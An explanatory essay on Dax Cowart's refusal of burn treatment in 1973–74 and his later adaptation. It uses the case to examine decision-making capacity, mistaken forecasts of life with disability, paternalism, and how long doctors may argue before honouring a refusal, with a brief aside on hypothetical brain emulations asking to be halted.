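# Dax Cowart's refusal of burn treatment and adaptation after catastrophic injury

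## Refusing treatment and predicting one's own future: the background

Dax Cowart (1947–2019) was an American lawyer and former Air Force pilot. In 1973, when he was twenty-five, a propane explosion in Texas burned about two-thirds of his body. For more than a year he asked his doctors to let him die, but they kept treating him. In a public conversation with the legal scholar Robert Burt in 1996, which the *Hastings Center Report* published as *Confronting Death*, Cowart said that he felt happier than most people, but that the doctors should have respected his refusals, even though he would then have died. He said that if the same thing happened again, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die. He added that he asked himself several times a year whether he would still want that freedom, and the answer was always "a resounding yes".

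*Getting Past Dax* (Gerrek, 2018) also describes Cowart as glad to be alive and as holding that his doctors should have permitted him to die. These views can seem contradictory. Cowart expected a life that was not worth living, but by his own account the life he got was worth living. One could conclude that he refused treatment by mistake, and that doctors who honoured his refusal would have let a man die who had decades of good life ahead of him.

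That argument leaves out the pain of the treatment itself, which was Cowart's overriding reason for refusing. He called his expected quality of life a distant second. The argument also moves from the claim that he was wrong to the claim that other people were entitled to overrule him, which needs its own support. Cowart accepted that he had been wrong about his quality of life, but he denied that this made the doctors right, because he believed freedom has to include the right to make some wrong choices.

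### Capacity, accuracy and authority

Discussions of the case tend to conflate three questions: whether Cowart had the capacity to make this decision, whether he was right about how his later life would go, and whether his refusal bound his doctors even if he was wrong.

The doctors had more than one reason for overriding Cowart's refusal. Winslade recalls in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that physicians in Dallas and Galveston disregarded his pleas because they considered him incompetent. But the psychiatrist Robert White, whom the Galveston hospital asked to assess him, concluded that he was "not in the least incompetent or mentally ill", as Parsi and Winslade report in *Why Dax’s Case Still Matters*, and the treatment continued. If capacity had been the deciding issue, White's finding should have settled the matter. By Cowart's account, the doctors also expected him to change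 his mind and want to live once they had brought him through treatment. Even if correct, that prediction about his later life would not show whether he had capacity in 1974.

Suppose a seventy-year-old man listens to his audiologist, can repeat what she told him, and turns down a hearing aid because he is sure he would hate wearing it. Suppose also that he is wrong, and would stop noticing it within a month. He still has the capacity to decide, and hardly anyone thinks his daughter may hold him down and put the hearing aid in. Now suppose instead that he is delirious with fever, refuses in the same words, and really would hate the hearing aid. His forecast is right only by luck, and his refusal doesn't settle the matter because he lacks capacity. Someone else will have to decide for him, and might well also decide against the hearing aid.

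Less is at stake in the hearing aid example, since the man can change his mind in the spring and a patient who dies of untreated burns cannot. Someone could reasonably hold that a refusal loses authority as the stakes rise, or when the patient can never reverse it. But defenders of that view have to argue for it as a claim about authority, because showing that the patient's forecast was bad is not enough to establish it.

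### What capacity requires

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice about one's own treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* traces the concept to the rise of informed consent in the second half of the twentieth century. There was little need to test patients' capacity until they began to make decisions that doctors had previously made for them. Clinicians then needed a fair way to identify patients who couldn't decide for themselves. A clinician who misjudges capacity can take away a capable patient's power to run her own life or leave an incapable patient without protection.

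The dominant test today comes from the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, the psychologist Thomas Grisso and their colleagues, and Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, sets out its four parts. The patient must be able to:

- understand the relevant facts, which a clinician usually checks by asking her to put them in her own words;
- appreciate them, which here means believing that they are true of her;
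- reason about them, at least to the extent of comparing several outcomes and seeing what each would mean for the things she cares about;
- reach a choice and make it known.

To illustrate the appreciation requirement, Hawkins describes a patient with psychosis in intensive care who understands that his doctors are telling him he is gravely ill, but believes that he is fine and that they are not really doctors. He lacks capacity because he understands what he is told but does not appreciate that it applies to him.

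The standard for capacity is deliberately low, because a test that most adults failed would return most medical decisions to doctors and relatives. Assessors must also look at how the patient reached her decision and may not fail her merely for what she chose, even if she chose death. So people with capacity will sometimes make choices they would regret. The four abilities don't require a patient to predict her future feelings well. She can know every fact on her chart, including that she will be permanently blind, and still be badly wrong about what being blind will feel like in ten years.

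Much of the writing on Cowart uses "competent" where a clinician would now say that a patient has capacity. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, a guide for emergency clinicians, reserves "competency" for a court's finding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this distinction breaks down in practice, and the two words are roughly interchangeable when applied to medical decisions.

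Hawkins thinks the standard test is too lenient, and hers is the most direct challenge to treating capacity and accuracy as separate. She describes a woman she calls Donna, an artist with diabetes who has fully adjusted to losing one leg. Donna calmly agrees to the amputation of the other. Just after the operation, she refuses everything except comfort care, including routine antibiotics. Her husband has visited the ward to tell her he is leaving. She passes the test, develops an infection and dies. Donna understands her options perfectly well, but in her shock she cannot give any weight to her probable future, in which she would still have her work and friends.

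Hawkins proposes that capacity should mean the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can. A patient with all four abilities would still lack capacity for a particular decision if there was good evidence that she was making a serious mistake about her own good, judged by what matters to her, and she was in a condition known to make such mistakes more likely than usual. Hawkins says that using either criterion alone would be ethically problematic.

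On Hawkins's view, a patient's bad forecast can count against their capacity, but only if a recognised cause of bad forecasts is also present. In Cowart's case, the result would depend on whether severe burns and uncontrolled pain are such a cause. It would also depend on how much his suffering should weigh against his later life, since Hawkins counts suffering as part of welfare. Neither question has an obvious answer. Patients who pass her stricter test may still decide against their own interests.

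### Refusals, forecasts and adaptation

An informed refusal is a capable patient's decision to decline treatment, made with knowledge of the consequences. It is less clear how much knowledge is enough. In the 1996 conversation, Burt wanted to know how much contact Cowart had had with seriously disabled people when he refused, and whether he had a realistic idea of what he would be able to do. Cowart probably knew enough if being informed requires only knowledge of the medical facts. But if it requires understanding what life with those injuries is like for people who have them, very few newly injured patients would qualify in the first weeks, and an honest attempt to inform them would take time.

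The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interference with someone against their will on the claim that they will be better off or protected from harm. Forced treatment given for that reason is paternalistic whether or not the patient ends up better off. Cowart's treatment fits this definition. He said that his doctors honestly believed they were acting in his best interest, and that he was grateful to them for that much.

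An affective forecast is a prediction of how one will feel in a future situation. Cowart made one when he judged that he would never want to live blind, disfigured and without the use of his fingers. His doctors also made one about him when they assumed he would change his mind.

Adaptation is the partial or full recovery of well-being after a lasting change in circumstances. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, describes physical adaptation, in which people find new ways to do old tasks, and psychological adaptation, in which they shift their goals and find purpose in different parts of their lives. Adaptation can take years. Cowart said it took him seven to reach the point where life was really worth living. A forecast of misery can therefore be right about the first several years but wrong about the following thirty, so any judgment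 of its accuracy has to specify the period.

The disability paradox is the finding that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life when outsiders expect a poor one. The outsiders include most newly injured patients, who have been disabled for only a few days or weeks. If the finding holds up, a patient who refuses treatment because he dreads life with a disability is making a kind of prediction that is often wrong. This is a reason to doubt the accuracy of his prediction, but not his capacity to decide, unless something like Hawkins's proposal is correct. It also does not settle whether he has the authority to refuse treatment.

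### American law and medical custom, 1973 to 1990

Burt disagreed with Cowart about a good deal, but he agreed that before 1974 most physicians assumed they knew what was best and that patients should go along. Parsi and Winslade write that informed consent was already a fairly well developed doctrine by the early 1970s, but some people still found it radical that a patient with capacity could refuse any treatment, even one that would save his life.

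Cowart liked to quote Warren Burger, later chief justice, who had written as an appeals-court judge that the right to be left alone covers many foolish and unreasonable ideas, "such as refusing medical treatment even at great risk". But Burger was writing in dissent, so his opinion did not give patients a legal right they could enforce.

Gerrek recounts that in 1978 the National Institutes of Health issued a consensus statement on burn therapy, which held that physical or emotional shock makes burn patients unable to contribute to early decisions about their care. Taken literally, this means that all burn patients lack capacity at that stage because of their diagnosis, an inference assessors today are not supposed to make. The statement also covers only early decisions, whereas Cowart was still refusing treatment many months after the explosion.

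His refusals never came before a court, so his case set no precedent. The cases that changed the law concerned patients who could not speak for themselves. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court supported the right of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, to have a surrogate decide about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. California passed its Natural Death Act that year in direct response, and dozens of states followed with similar laws in the 1980s. In 1990 the United States Supreme Court decided the case of Nancy Cruzan, who was in the same condition and whose parents wanted to end the treatment keeping her alive. The Court held that Missouri could demand "clear and convincing" evidence of her wishes before allowing this. The majority assumed, for the purposes of the case, that a competent person would have a constitutional right to refuse life-saving food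 and water.

That assumption is the part relevant to a patient like Cowart, who was awake and had been refusing treatment for months. Parsi and Winslade now call it axiomatic in bioethics that a patient with capacity may refuse even life-saving treatment. Practice is less uniform. They report that a burn physician in Alabama told the philosopher Greg Pence, "They all want to die, and I just ignore them." This is one doctor's remark, reported second-hand, and hardly evidence of what burn units generally do. Cowart himself worried that such a right is hard to enforce from a hospital bed unless someone present has the power to act for the patient.

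### Emulations and halt requests

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure and function closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Such an emulation would presumably have the memories and speech habits of the person whose brain was copied, and it could make requests. A halt request is an emulation's request to be stopped permanently.

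If an emulation asked to be shut down, the people running it could answer as Cowart's doctors did: it has just been through a shock, it cannot yet know what its life will be like, and people who go through terrible changes often end up glad to be alive. The evidence for that answer comes from burn survivors, people with spinal cord injuries and others whose bodies changed suddenly and permanently. Whether it applies to an emulation depends on how accurate the emulation is. The operators would also have to ask whether the emulation had capacity, which a copying fault might have damaged, and whether they were bound by its request in any case. Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would feel anything. If it felt nothing, it would have no suffering to end and no later happiness to wait for, but the operators could hardly be sure of that.

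They would also have nobody to consult who had been through it before. Graham discusses a distantly similar problem with patients who seem to be in a vegetative state but whose brain scans show that they are aware. Graham argues that healthy people already misjudge life with familiar disabilities and are likely to do worse with a condition this strange. Graham concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who claim that such lives are not worth living, because letting someone die normally harms them, especially when they have expressed no wish to die. An emulation's condition would be stranger still, which seems to strengthen the case for doubting anyone's first impression of it, including the emulation's own. But an emulation that had made a halt request would have expressed a wish to die.

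## Cowart's injury, his refusals and his later life

### The explosion

On 25 July 1973, Cowart and his father, Ray, drove to look at land in East Texas that Ray hoped to buy. Cowart came from Henderson, also in East Texas, where he had played tailback for the high school football team. He rode in rodeos, had a degree in finance and had flown cargo planes in Vietnam. According to The New York Times' *Dax Cowart, Who Suffered for Patients’ Rights, Dies at 71* (2019), he was by then in the reserves and looking for work as a civilian pilot. Parsi and Winslade write that he planned to follow his father into real estate, so he may have been considering both.

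When the two men got back to their car, it wouldn't start. They had parked in a dry riverbed above a leaking propane pipeline. Propane is heavier than air, so the gas had pooled in the low ground around them. Ray got out and opened the hood while his son kept trying the ignition, until a spark from the engine set off the gas. Gerrek instead places the car on a bridge over the pipe.

Ray collapsed. Cowart got out of the car and ran almost half a mile through the fire before he met a farmer and the farmer's nephew, who went to call ambulances. He asked the farmer to bring him a gun. As Cowart later told it, the farmer asked why, and Cowart said he was a dead man anyway and had to put himself out of his misery. The farmer said kindly that he couldn't do that.

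The New York Times obituary counts Cowart's request minutes after the explosion as the first of the many times he begged to die. It differed from the later ones because he assumed then that he would die whatever anyone did, so he was asking for a faster death. In hospital he was refusing treatment that could save him, and only those refusals involved predicting what his life would be like if he survived.

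Ray died on the way to hospital. The physician Jean Abbott writes in *Dax Cowart died* (2019) that Cowart went to a local hospital and then to Dallas, travelling for hours without any pain medicine.

Accounts differ on how much of his skin was burned. Gerrek gives 65 per cent, and the introduction to Cowart and Burt's 1996 conversation gives more than two-thirds. The highest figure, 75 per cent, comes from a college course page, Pecorino (2002), in *Rights, Truth and Consent*. An annotation of one of the films about him, in a medical humanities database at NYU, gives 68 per cent for third-degree burns alone (burns through the full thickness of the skin), which is inconsistent with Gerrek's total of 65 per cent for burns of every depth. Most of the differences look like the result of rounding and copying, and all the figures indicate a very severe injury.

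Cowart lost both eyes, most of his nose, lips, eyelids and ears, and every finger except part of his left thumb. His hearing was also profoundly damaged, according to the family's notice in the *Houston Chronicle*, *Dax Cowart Obituary* (2019).

### Dallas, Houston and Galveston

Charles Baxter, an innovator in burn treatment, oversaw much of Cowart's care at Parkland Memorial Hospital in Dallas. Baxter's staff had to keep the wounds clean, cut away dead tissue and graft skin over the living tissue. For Cowart, the worst part was the "tankings", in which they lowered him into a tank of bleach solution to disinfect the burns. Tanking was common at the time for patients with burns over most of the body.

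Cowart said in the film *Dax's Case* that he got very heavy doses of morphine before the tankings, but that they still felt like alcohol on raw flesh. Abbott describes pain relief over the whole period as minimal. Both accounts can be true, because a large dose before a procedure may still be too little, and it gives no relief once it has worn off. Cowart told Burt's audience he had assumed that doctors in 1973 would not let a patient go through that kind of pain. He learned afterwards that they could have done much more to relieve it.

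One episode from his own treatment supports him on this. The director of the burn ward wanted to operate on Cowart's fingers, hoping to restore some use of a hand. Cowart refused because earlier surgery on his hands had hurt so much. A medical student who visited every day, and whom he liked, asked him why and whether he would agree if someone guaranteed to keep him out of pain. Cowart doubted that a student could guarantee that. But the student kept talking to him, the director came and promised as much pain medication as he could give without endangering Cowart's life, and Cowart agreed to the operation. The director kept his word, so on that occasion at least, a doctor could control the pain once he had decided to make that a condition of treatment.

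Parsi and Winslade write that after eight months in Dallas, Cowart moved to a rehabilitation hospital in Houston. He tried rehabilitation briefly, then refused further treatment, and the rehabilitation physician accepted his refusal. His burns were still open to infection, and according to Pecorino, he would have died if doctors had let his skin infections spread. His mother Ada Cowart and his attorney took him against his will to the burn unit at John Sealy Hospital in Galveston, where the painful procedures began again.

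Sources agree more closely on the total time than on how it was divided. The New York Times and the family both give fourteen months, and Pecorino gives fifteen months in three hospitals. If the first eight were in Dallas, as in Parsi and Winslade's version, about six remain for Houston and Galveston together. Gerrek divides the fourteen months into six in hospital and eight in rehabilitation. Both versions use the same two numbers in opposite order, so somebody may have swapped them. Parsi and Winslade's version is more likely because it fits the two acute burn wards mentioned in the introduction to the 1996 conversation, and because Winslade had known Cowart since the early 1980s.

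The New York Times says Ada Cowart and the family's lawyer were in charge of her son's care. She had lost her husband in the explosion and wanted her son's treatment to continue. Relatives normally consent for patients who cannot decide, as Andrea Rubin's father did in 2014 while she was sedated after a car fire. But Cowart was a conscious adult who was refusing treatment, so his mother's consent could replace his only if he lacked capacity. By his account, nobody asked a psychiatrist whether he did until he had been in hospital for almost a year.

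### The search for a lawyer

An attorney who had been a friend of Cowart's father for many years was already suing the oil company responsible for the pipeline on Cowart's behalf. He is probably also the attorney who helped take Cowart to Galveston, though the accounts don't name him. Cowart asked him to help get the treatment stopped. The attorney refused, but he did tell the doctors that it was ridiculous not to do more about the pain.

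In the 1996 conversation with Burt, Cowart described what he tried next. He asked relatives and friends to find him another lawyer, without success. He asked the hospital staff to take him to a pay phone on his floor, but they told him there wasn't one. He asked to go down to the lobby, but they said burn patients couldn't leave the ward. He could hear a telephone ringing at the nurses' station and asked to use it, but they said it was for staff only. He then dictated a letter in private to a nurse, who apparently addressed it to Cowart's uncle. The letter, or a copy of it, ended up in the doctor's file without Cowart's knowledge.

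Cowart gave this account more than twenty years later, when he was a trial lawyer, and the staff might have remembered it differently. Each answer he reports could have been an ordinary ward rule. But whether or not anyone meant to keep him from a lawyer, he could not reach one. He couldn't see, dial or write, so he needed help with every step, and the people he had to ask worked for the doctors he wanted to stop.

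### Robert White's examination

The psychiatrist Robert White finally found Cowart a lawyer, though the Galveston doctors had called White in for a different purpose. NYU's annotation describes his task as determining Cowart's competency, given Cowart's persistent requests to end the treatments, go home and die. Parsi and Winslade write that the physicians wanted to know whether Cowart was incompetent so that they could treat him against his will. Cowart himself said they had brought White in to declare him incompetent and had shown no interest in getting a psychiatrist to help him with his distress.

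White and a second psychiatrist both found Cowart competent. White had two theories about the refusal. One was that pain was driving it, and that better pain control might change Cowart's mind. The other was that Cowart needed to feel in control, and would want treatment once he had shown that he could refuse it. Cowart said the second theory was wrong. If it had been right, letting him refuse would have been the quickest way to get his consent. A doctor in Houston had already done something like this by accepting his refusal, but his mother still had to take him to Galveston against his will.

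Burt questioned how realistic Cowart's view of his future had been, and placed White's interview just a few months after the accident. Cowart's own estimate of "almost a year" is more plausible, because he had first spent eight months in Dallas and a spell in Houston. By the time he talked to White, he had been blind for most of a year and knew more about blindness than he had in the ambulance or during his first days in intensive care. But he had spent nearly all of that time in hospital, in pain, and knew next to nothing about living blind in his own home, with work to do.

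Because of its timing, White's finding is good evidence about Cowart's capacity in 1974 but much weaker evidence about his first weeks at Parkland, when no psychiatrist had assessed him. Someone could accept everything White concluded and still think Baxter's team was right to go ahead with treatment in August 1973.

White filmed an interview with Cowart and released it in 1974 as *Please Let Me Die*, with scenes of the burn treatments. Winslade thinks it shows that Cowart could argue calmly and rationally for his right to decide, even though he was heavily medicated. The interview shows only how Cowart reasoned at the time of filming, but Winslade saw no sign that the drugs had confused him, which is the usual worry about burn patients. In 1975 White and the philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt published a case study, "A Demand to Die", in the *Hastings Center Report*.

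None of this stopped the treatment. The hospital had asked for White's opinion but was free to ignore it unless a court ordered otherwise. White contacted an attorney, who came from Dallas to talk to Cowart. The attorney said he would do what he could, but Cowart never heard from him again.

### The reasons Cowart gave in 1974

White asked Cowart how he now felt about wanting the doctors to leave him alone. Cowart said he felt much the same as before. He might feel differently if he thought rehabilitation could enable him to walk and do other things normally, but he didn't know. He said his blindness was a big factor on its own, and he was sure that he did not want to go on "as a blind and a cripple". Burt printed the transcript in a 1979 book and read Cowart's answer aloud at their 1996 meeting.

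His mother remembered him saying that he would only be able to sit on a street corner and sell pencils. Parsi and Winslade remark that some of his early attitudes to disability would strike people as ableist today. These attitudes were also predictions about what he would be able to do, and his prediction about selling pencils was badly wrong.

In his remark about walking, Cowart tentatively described a condition under which he might want to live, and part of that condition came true when he walked again. Shelley Van Doran, a friend from law school, wrote in the guest book under his *Dax Cowart Obituary* that they used to go country-and-western dancing and that he was a great dancer. If someone had been able to tell him in 1974 that he would walk within a year or two, he might have changed his mind, or he might have said that he would still be blind. What he told White doesn't settle which,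 but it does suggest that at least one of his reasons rested on a medical question that his doctors could have discussed with him.

Pain does not appear in the answer that Burt read out, yet in 1996 Cowart called it his overriding reason and put quality of life a distant second. It is unclear whether he had reordered his reasons in the meantime.

Pain was probably part of the reason Cowart refused treatment. Burt read one passage from a longer interview, and White had asked about continuing treatment in general. Other evidence from the time points to pain. NYU's annotation describes Cowart's 1974 requests as requests to end painful treatments, and his attorney complained to the doctors about his pain. The most direct evidence is that he refused surgery on his hand because of pain, then accepted it when the director promised to control the pain.

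The ranking is harder to confirm. When a member of the 1996 audience asked whether proper pain relief would have changed his outlook, Cowart said that he had been concerned with the present, not the future. He knew the physical pain would end eventually, but he wasn't willing to bear it for that long. He added that even without the pain, his physical condition and what he saw as his future would have weighed against treatment. He thought someone could perhaps have persuaded him if he had had pain relief and much better professional support. His answer gives his dread of disability rather more weight than "a distant second" suggests. Each reason may have been enough for him on its own in 1974, and if so, it isn't very useful to ask which came first.

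### What the doctors thought

Some of the doctors believed that pain and drugs had clouded Cowart's mind. Baxter went further and doubted that Cowart meant what he was saying. In *The Baltimore Sun*, which ran a long series on the case in 1998, he compared Cowart to a child who doesn't want the shot "but then holds out his arm to get it" (quoted in *The New York Times*).

This view has some merit. People do protest against treatment they mean to accept, and a doctor who took every "let me die" literally would let patients die who had only wanted to be heard. According to Pecorino, Burt also thought Cowart had shown signs of being unsure that he wanted to die. The hand operation might be one such sign, because a man who expects to die soon has little use for a working hand. But it could equally show that Cowart had given up hope of being allowed to die and was preparing to live with his injuries.

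Cowart's description of the treatment is hard to reconcile with Baxter's comparison to a held-out arm. When asked whether he had physically resisted, Cowart said he would have done anything to keep the staff away, and had used everything he had. The comparison also leaves patients no way to refuse. If saying no for months doesn't count, it is hard to see what Cowart could have done to convince Baxter.

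Duane Larson, who directed the burn unit at Galveston, said in *Dax's Case* that no other burn patient had made it so clear to him that they really wanted to die. Baxter had overridden Cowart's wish believing it was not real, but Larson later described it as entirely real, even though his own unit had also overridden it. He was still uneasy about this ten years on. He said the memory had stayed with him throughout his career, and that whenever a critically ill patient's care came down to life or death, he thought of Cowart and asked himself whether to stop or continue, a question to which he had no general answer.

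In an interview that Gerrek quotes, Cowart conceded to the doctors that he doubted a physician could ever be absolutely sure that a patient really wants to die and will not change his mind. He also had a hunch that fighting the treatment had helped to keep him alive, which was the opposite of what he wanted. He had heard about a burn nurse, gone before he arrived, who was so rough and rude that her patients would gladly have killed her. Her colleagues noticed that some of those patients survived when they weren't expected to. Cowart thought that strong feeling of any kind might help a patient live. He offered this only as a guess, and an anecdote about one nurse can't support more than that.

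### The seven years after

Near the end of his time on the burn ward, someone told Cowart that he would live whether or not he had one last skin graft. He could no longer die by refusing treatment, so he decided to make the best of a bad situation, but by his own admission he didn't manage it.

After fourteen months the hospital discharged him to his mother's care. He had a reconstructed face and blue plastic eyes. He depended on someone else for practically everything and said he felt more or less like a caged animal. He tried to kill himself twice in the years that followed. He sometimes counted as a third attempt the time he climbed over the rails of his hospital bed and tried to reach an eighth-storey window.

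He also lay awake for most of the night and could hardly stay awake during the day. He was trying to get through law school, and each time he felt he was making progress, the sleeplessness came back and he couldn't function. In 1980 he got help from Robert White, the psychiatrist who had found him competent six years earlier. White improved his sleep, and Cowart considered this the turning point in his life.

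The seven years Cowart spoke of in the 1996 conversation run from the explosion in July 1973 to 1980. Winslade writes that Cowart was depressed for nearly ten years. The two figures may describe different points in a slow recovery, since a man can find life worth living before his depression has gone. By the autumn of 1984, when the story in *Dax's Case* ends, he was calling himself happy.

Cowart's recovery began when somebody treated his insomnia, and judging by his account, somebody might have treated it in 1975. Seven years is therefore not a good measure of how long it takes to get used to blindness and the loss of one's fingers. He might have recovered in three years with better care, though without White he might not have recovered at all. Cowart also complained that patients who leave an expensive hospital often have only understaffed and underfunded agencies to rely on.

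For most of the 1970s, Cowart's forecast of his own life was more accurate than his doctors'. An interviewer in 1977 would probably have described him as a patient who had predicted a miserable life and got one. If he had died in either of his suicide attempts, people would now cite the case as one in which doctors forced a man through fourteen months of agony and he killed himself anyway, and nobody could have asked him later whether he was glad to be alive. The happy outcome that makes Cowart such a striking example depended on his narrowly surviving both attempts and on White's help with his sleep.

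### Law, marriage and death

Cowart earned his law degree from Texas Tech University in 1986. He couldn't read print and had no fingertips to read Braille with, so he studied by listening to recordings of lectures and case law and remembering what he heard. Born Donald, he took the name Dax after the explosion because he could hear it more easily.

He ran his own practice for a time, consulted for other firms and worked with the trial lawyer Bob Hilliard in Corpus Christi. In 1998 he won a $7.5 million verdict in San Diego, Texas, for a woman who was paralysed when she fell through the floor of a house she was cleaning. He also taught trial skills at the Trial Lawyer's College in Wyoming. His family's obituary describes trial work as the closest he could get, with his injuries, to flying, riding bulls and playing football. He seems to have adapted by giving up those activities and finding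 some of the same excitement in trial work.

By 1996 he was taking karate lessons and writing poetry, and he had climbed a fifty-foot utility pole with a safety line. In later years he sailed with friends in Texas and grew avocados in California. Two marriages ended in divorce, and in 2003 he married Samantha Berryessa, who was also a lawyer.

He had advantages that many people with his injuries lack. A notice for *Dax's Case*, a 1989 essay collection edited by Lonnie Kliever and named after the film, describes him as financially secure. Parsi and Winslade credit his wives, friends and colleagues with helping him to live as he did. They also credit the Veterans Administration, the federal agency that provides health care for former soldiers, which helped him later. These advantages don't make his contentment less real, but they make it safer to conclude that a man as badly injured as Cowart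 can be happy than that he will be.

His last years were physically harder. His widow wrote in the guest book that he had found travelling very difficult for many years, and she thanked the nurses who came to the house. Winslade visited him not long before he died, and they talked for five hours. Cowart died at home in Fallbrook, California, on 28 April 2019, aged 71, of complications of leukaemia and liver cancer.

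### The films and the retellings

Because the case never went to trial, no court heard witnesses or made findings of fact, and most of what people know about it comes from films and Cowart's talks. The journalist Keith Burton saw *Please Let Me Die* at a bioethics seminar in Dallas in 1979 and wanted to know what had happened to the patient. He contacted Cowart and his mother, which led to *Dax's Case*, an hour-long documentary that most sources date to 1984 and NYU to 1985. An ABC News segment followed in 1999, and another documentary, *Dax Cowart – 40 Years Later*, in 2012 or 2013.

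*Dax's Case* is the most useful of these for anyone who wants more than one side. Four of Cowart's doctors speak in it, along with his attorney, his mother and a lifelong friend. The disagreement is still unresolved when the film ends, with Cowart describing his life as happy but insisting that the doctors should have let him die, and the people close to him thankful that they did not. The film was made for Concern for Dying, a group that promoted living wills and so had its own position on the question.

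In *Dax Redacted*, the bioethicist Tod Chambers (1996) compared four written and filmed presentations of the case as pieces of storytelling. He argued that each teller conceals the features of the story that would challenge the argument it is meant to support. "Conceals" is a strong word, since anyone who tells a fourteen-month story in two pages has to leave most of it out, but the same pattern is easy to find in later versions.

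Two accounts of Cowart's refusal are accurate but incomplete. According to the family's obituary, he asked only that doctors relieve his pain so that he could die. This omits what he told White about being blind and crippled, the part of his refusal that his later life most obviously contradicts. A reader who saw only the obituary would think that Cowart had made no prediction about life with his disabilities. Burt, who wanted to question Cowart's picture of disability, read out a passage on that subject that doesn't mention pain. Someone who knew only that passage would think that Cowart refused treatment solely because of the life he predicted.

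Accounts of the case leave out the rehabilitation doctor in Houston even more often. He listened to Cowart's refusal and was prepared to honour it, but Cowart's mother and his attorney then took Cowart to a hospital that would not. The New York Times describes Cowart's move from Dallas to Galveston without mentioning the doctor, and Gerrek's summary mentions a rehabilitation facility but not that a doctor there agreed to stop treatment. Leaving him out makes the story about one patient against the whole medical profession of 1973.

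## Does his later contentment show that the refusals should have been overridden?

By 1996 Cowart was glad of his life, which he had only because his doctors had overridden his refusals. In his dialogue with Burt, he dismissed the argument that this made them right as "all's well that ends well", because it ignored the pain he had gone through to get there.

Cowart was making two claims. He thought the treatment had cost him more than anyone should have to pay. Pecorino quotes him as saying that the price in pain "was much too high", and that people don't seem to understand that pain can make death the better option. He also thought the decision belonged to him whatever the price. He told Burt's audience that people are born with the right to control their own bodies and need not ask a government, a doctor or a relative for it. He agreed with the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart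 Mill that people should decide for themselves about acts that concern only themselves. (His mother, who had just lost her husband, might have disputed that his death would concern only him.)

Whether the treatment was worth the pain and whether the patient should have had a choice are separate questions. A patient might think his treatment was well worth the pain and still resent having had no choice. Another might think it was not nearly worth it but accept that doctors may insist on it. In a late statement that Parsi and Winslade quote, Cowart still held that the treatment had not been worth the pain and that he should have had the choice.

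### Pain and the forecast

Cowart admitted to being wrong only about his future quality of life, which he ranked far behind pain among his reasons for refusing. His later happiness is evidence about that prediction, but not about how much the tankings hurt. If the pain was reason enough to refuse, his refusal would have been justified even if he had predicted his quality of life correctly.

Cowart often asked himself whether he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment if he were in the same circumstances but knew the life that would follow. He still wanted it. This is a fair test of whether pain alone was enough reason for him to refuse, because it removes his mistaken forecast and leaves the pain. But his answer shows what he would choose as a lawyer in 1996, and is weaker evidence of why he refused as a patient in 1974.

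In 1974 Cowart told White that he might feel differently if he could expect to walk again. This fits less well with his later ranking, because if pain overrode everything else, the prospect of walking should have made no difference. But he hedged the remark, and by then he was near the end of his fourteen months of treatment, with much less left to refuse than at the start. Pain could have been overriding in August 1973 and only one of two serious reasons by the following summer. If so, his later ranking is roughly right for the whole period but oversimplifies his reasons at the time of the interview.

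### How long a doctor may go on arguing

Burt objected to Cowart's forecast of what his life would be like. He thought that most people who are not disabled try hard to forget that they could become so, and that they hold stereotyped views of what disabled people can do. Cowart had been very able-bodied and proud of his physical prowess. The explosion disabled him in an afternoon, but he still had his old attitudes in the burn ward. Burt suspected that he still saw himself as able-bodied. If so, when he judged that life "as a blind and a cripple" was not worth having, he was judging it much as someone who wasn't disabled would.

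Burt concluded that a doctor who hears a refusal should ask for the patient's reasons, argue if she disagrees, and bring in other people to talk to him. She must not simply say "OK, great" and act on the refusal. If he tells her it is none of her business, she should answer that it is, because she is another human being involved in his life. Burt thought none of this could happen in ten minutes or a day with a man who was in pain and grieving for his father.

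He agreed that there must be an "end of the day", after which a doctor may no longer treat a capable patient against his will, and that doctors should make this clear from the beginning. He said he was puzzled about whether he and Cowart significantly disagreed.

Burt and Cowart did disagree about how long others may try to change a patient's mind before accepting a refusal. Burt asked Cowart to imagine visiting a patient in his old situation who wanted treatment to stop. Cowart said he would ask why, expect to hear about pain, and ask whether better pain relief would change things. He would describe his own life, including the seven years it took to become worth living. He was willing to confront the patient and have a lively debate, but if the patient still refused, at some point Cowart would have to accept it.

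When Burt pressed him for a time limit, Cowart said that an hour had been an eternity with the pain he was in, and that he would allow no more than a day in such cases. For less severe pain, he might extend that to a week or perhaps a month. If pain was not an issue and nothing else made the situation as urgent, he would accept weeks, maybe even months, but not years. He would have liked the right to decide immediately for himself, but he was willing to give up some autonomy "in the interest of better decisions being made".

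This is a substantial concession, because someone who lets doctors wait a month before honouring a refusal no longer believes that a capable patient's refusal binds them at once. Cowart can keep the rest of his position if the delay is meant to improve the patient's decision rather than to get him through treatment he will later be glad of. A patient who spends three weeks getting his pain under control and talking to a blind man who practises law is better placed to choose, and he may still choose to die. If the staff use those weeks to finish his skin grafts, they have made part of the choice for him.

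Cowart thought doctors would treat any maximum period as the standard one and never let a patient go sooner. He also didn't know how to protect a patient who had given up some autonomy, listened to the doctors, and tried what they suggested, but still wanted to refuse.

The problem is worse with burns, because the patient needs treatment to stay alive during the discussion. In 1973 that meant more tankings, so a long discussion would have put Cowart through more of the pain he wanted to stop. When an audience member raised this with Burt, he replied that he wanted the time so that the doctor could find the pain relief he was sure existed. If she couldn't get it, or it didn't work, he said, she should go back to the patient, admit that she had failed and accept that he had had enough.

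By Cowart's account, his doctors fell well short of Burt's standard for most of his time in hospital. Burt's point about able-bodied prejudice is a good reason not to act on a refusal in the first days after an injury, but it is much too weak to justify fourteen months of forced treatment.

### Approval after the event

Some philosophers have tried to justify paternalism by subsequent consent, the approval a person gives after their choice has been overridden. Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will come to see the wisdom of it. Rosemary Carter developed this suggestion into a theory, first in a master's thesis and then in a journal article.

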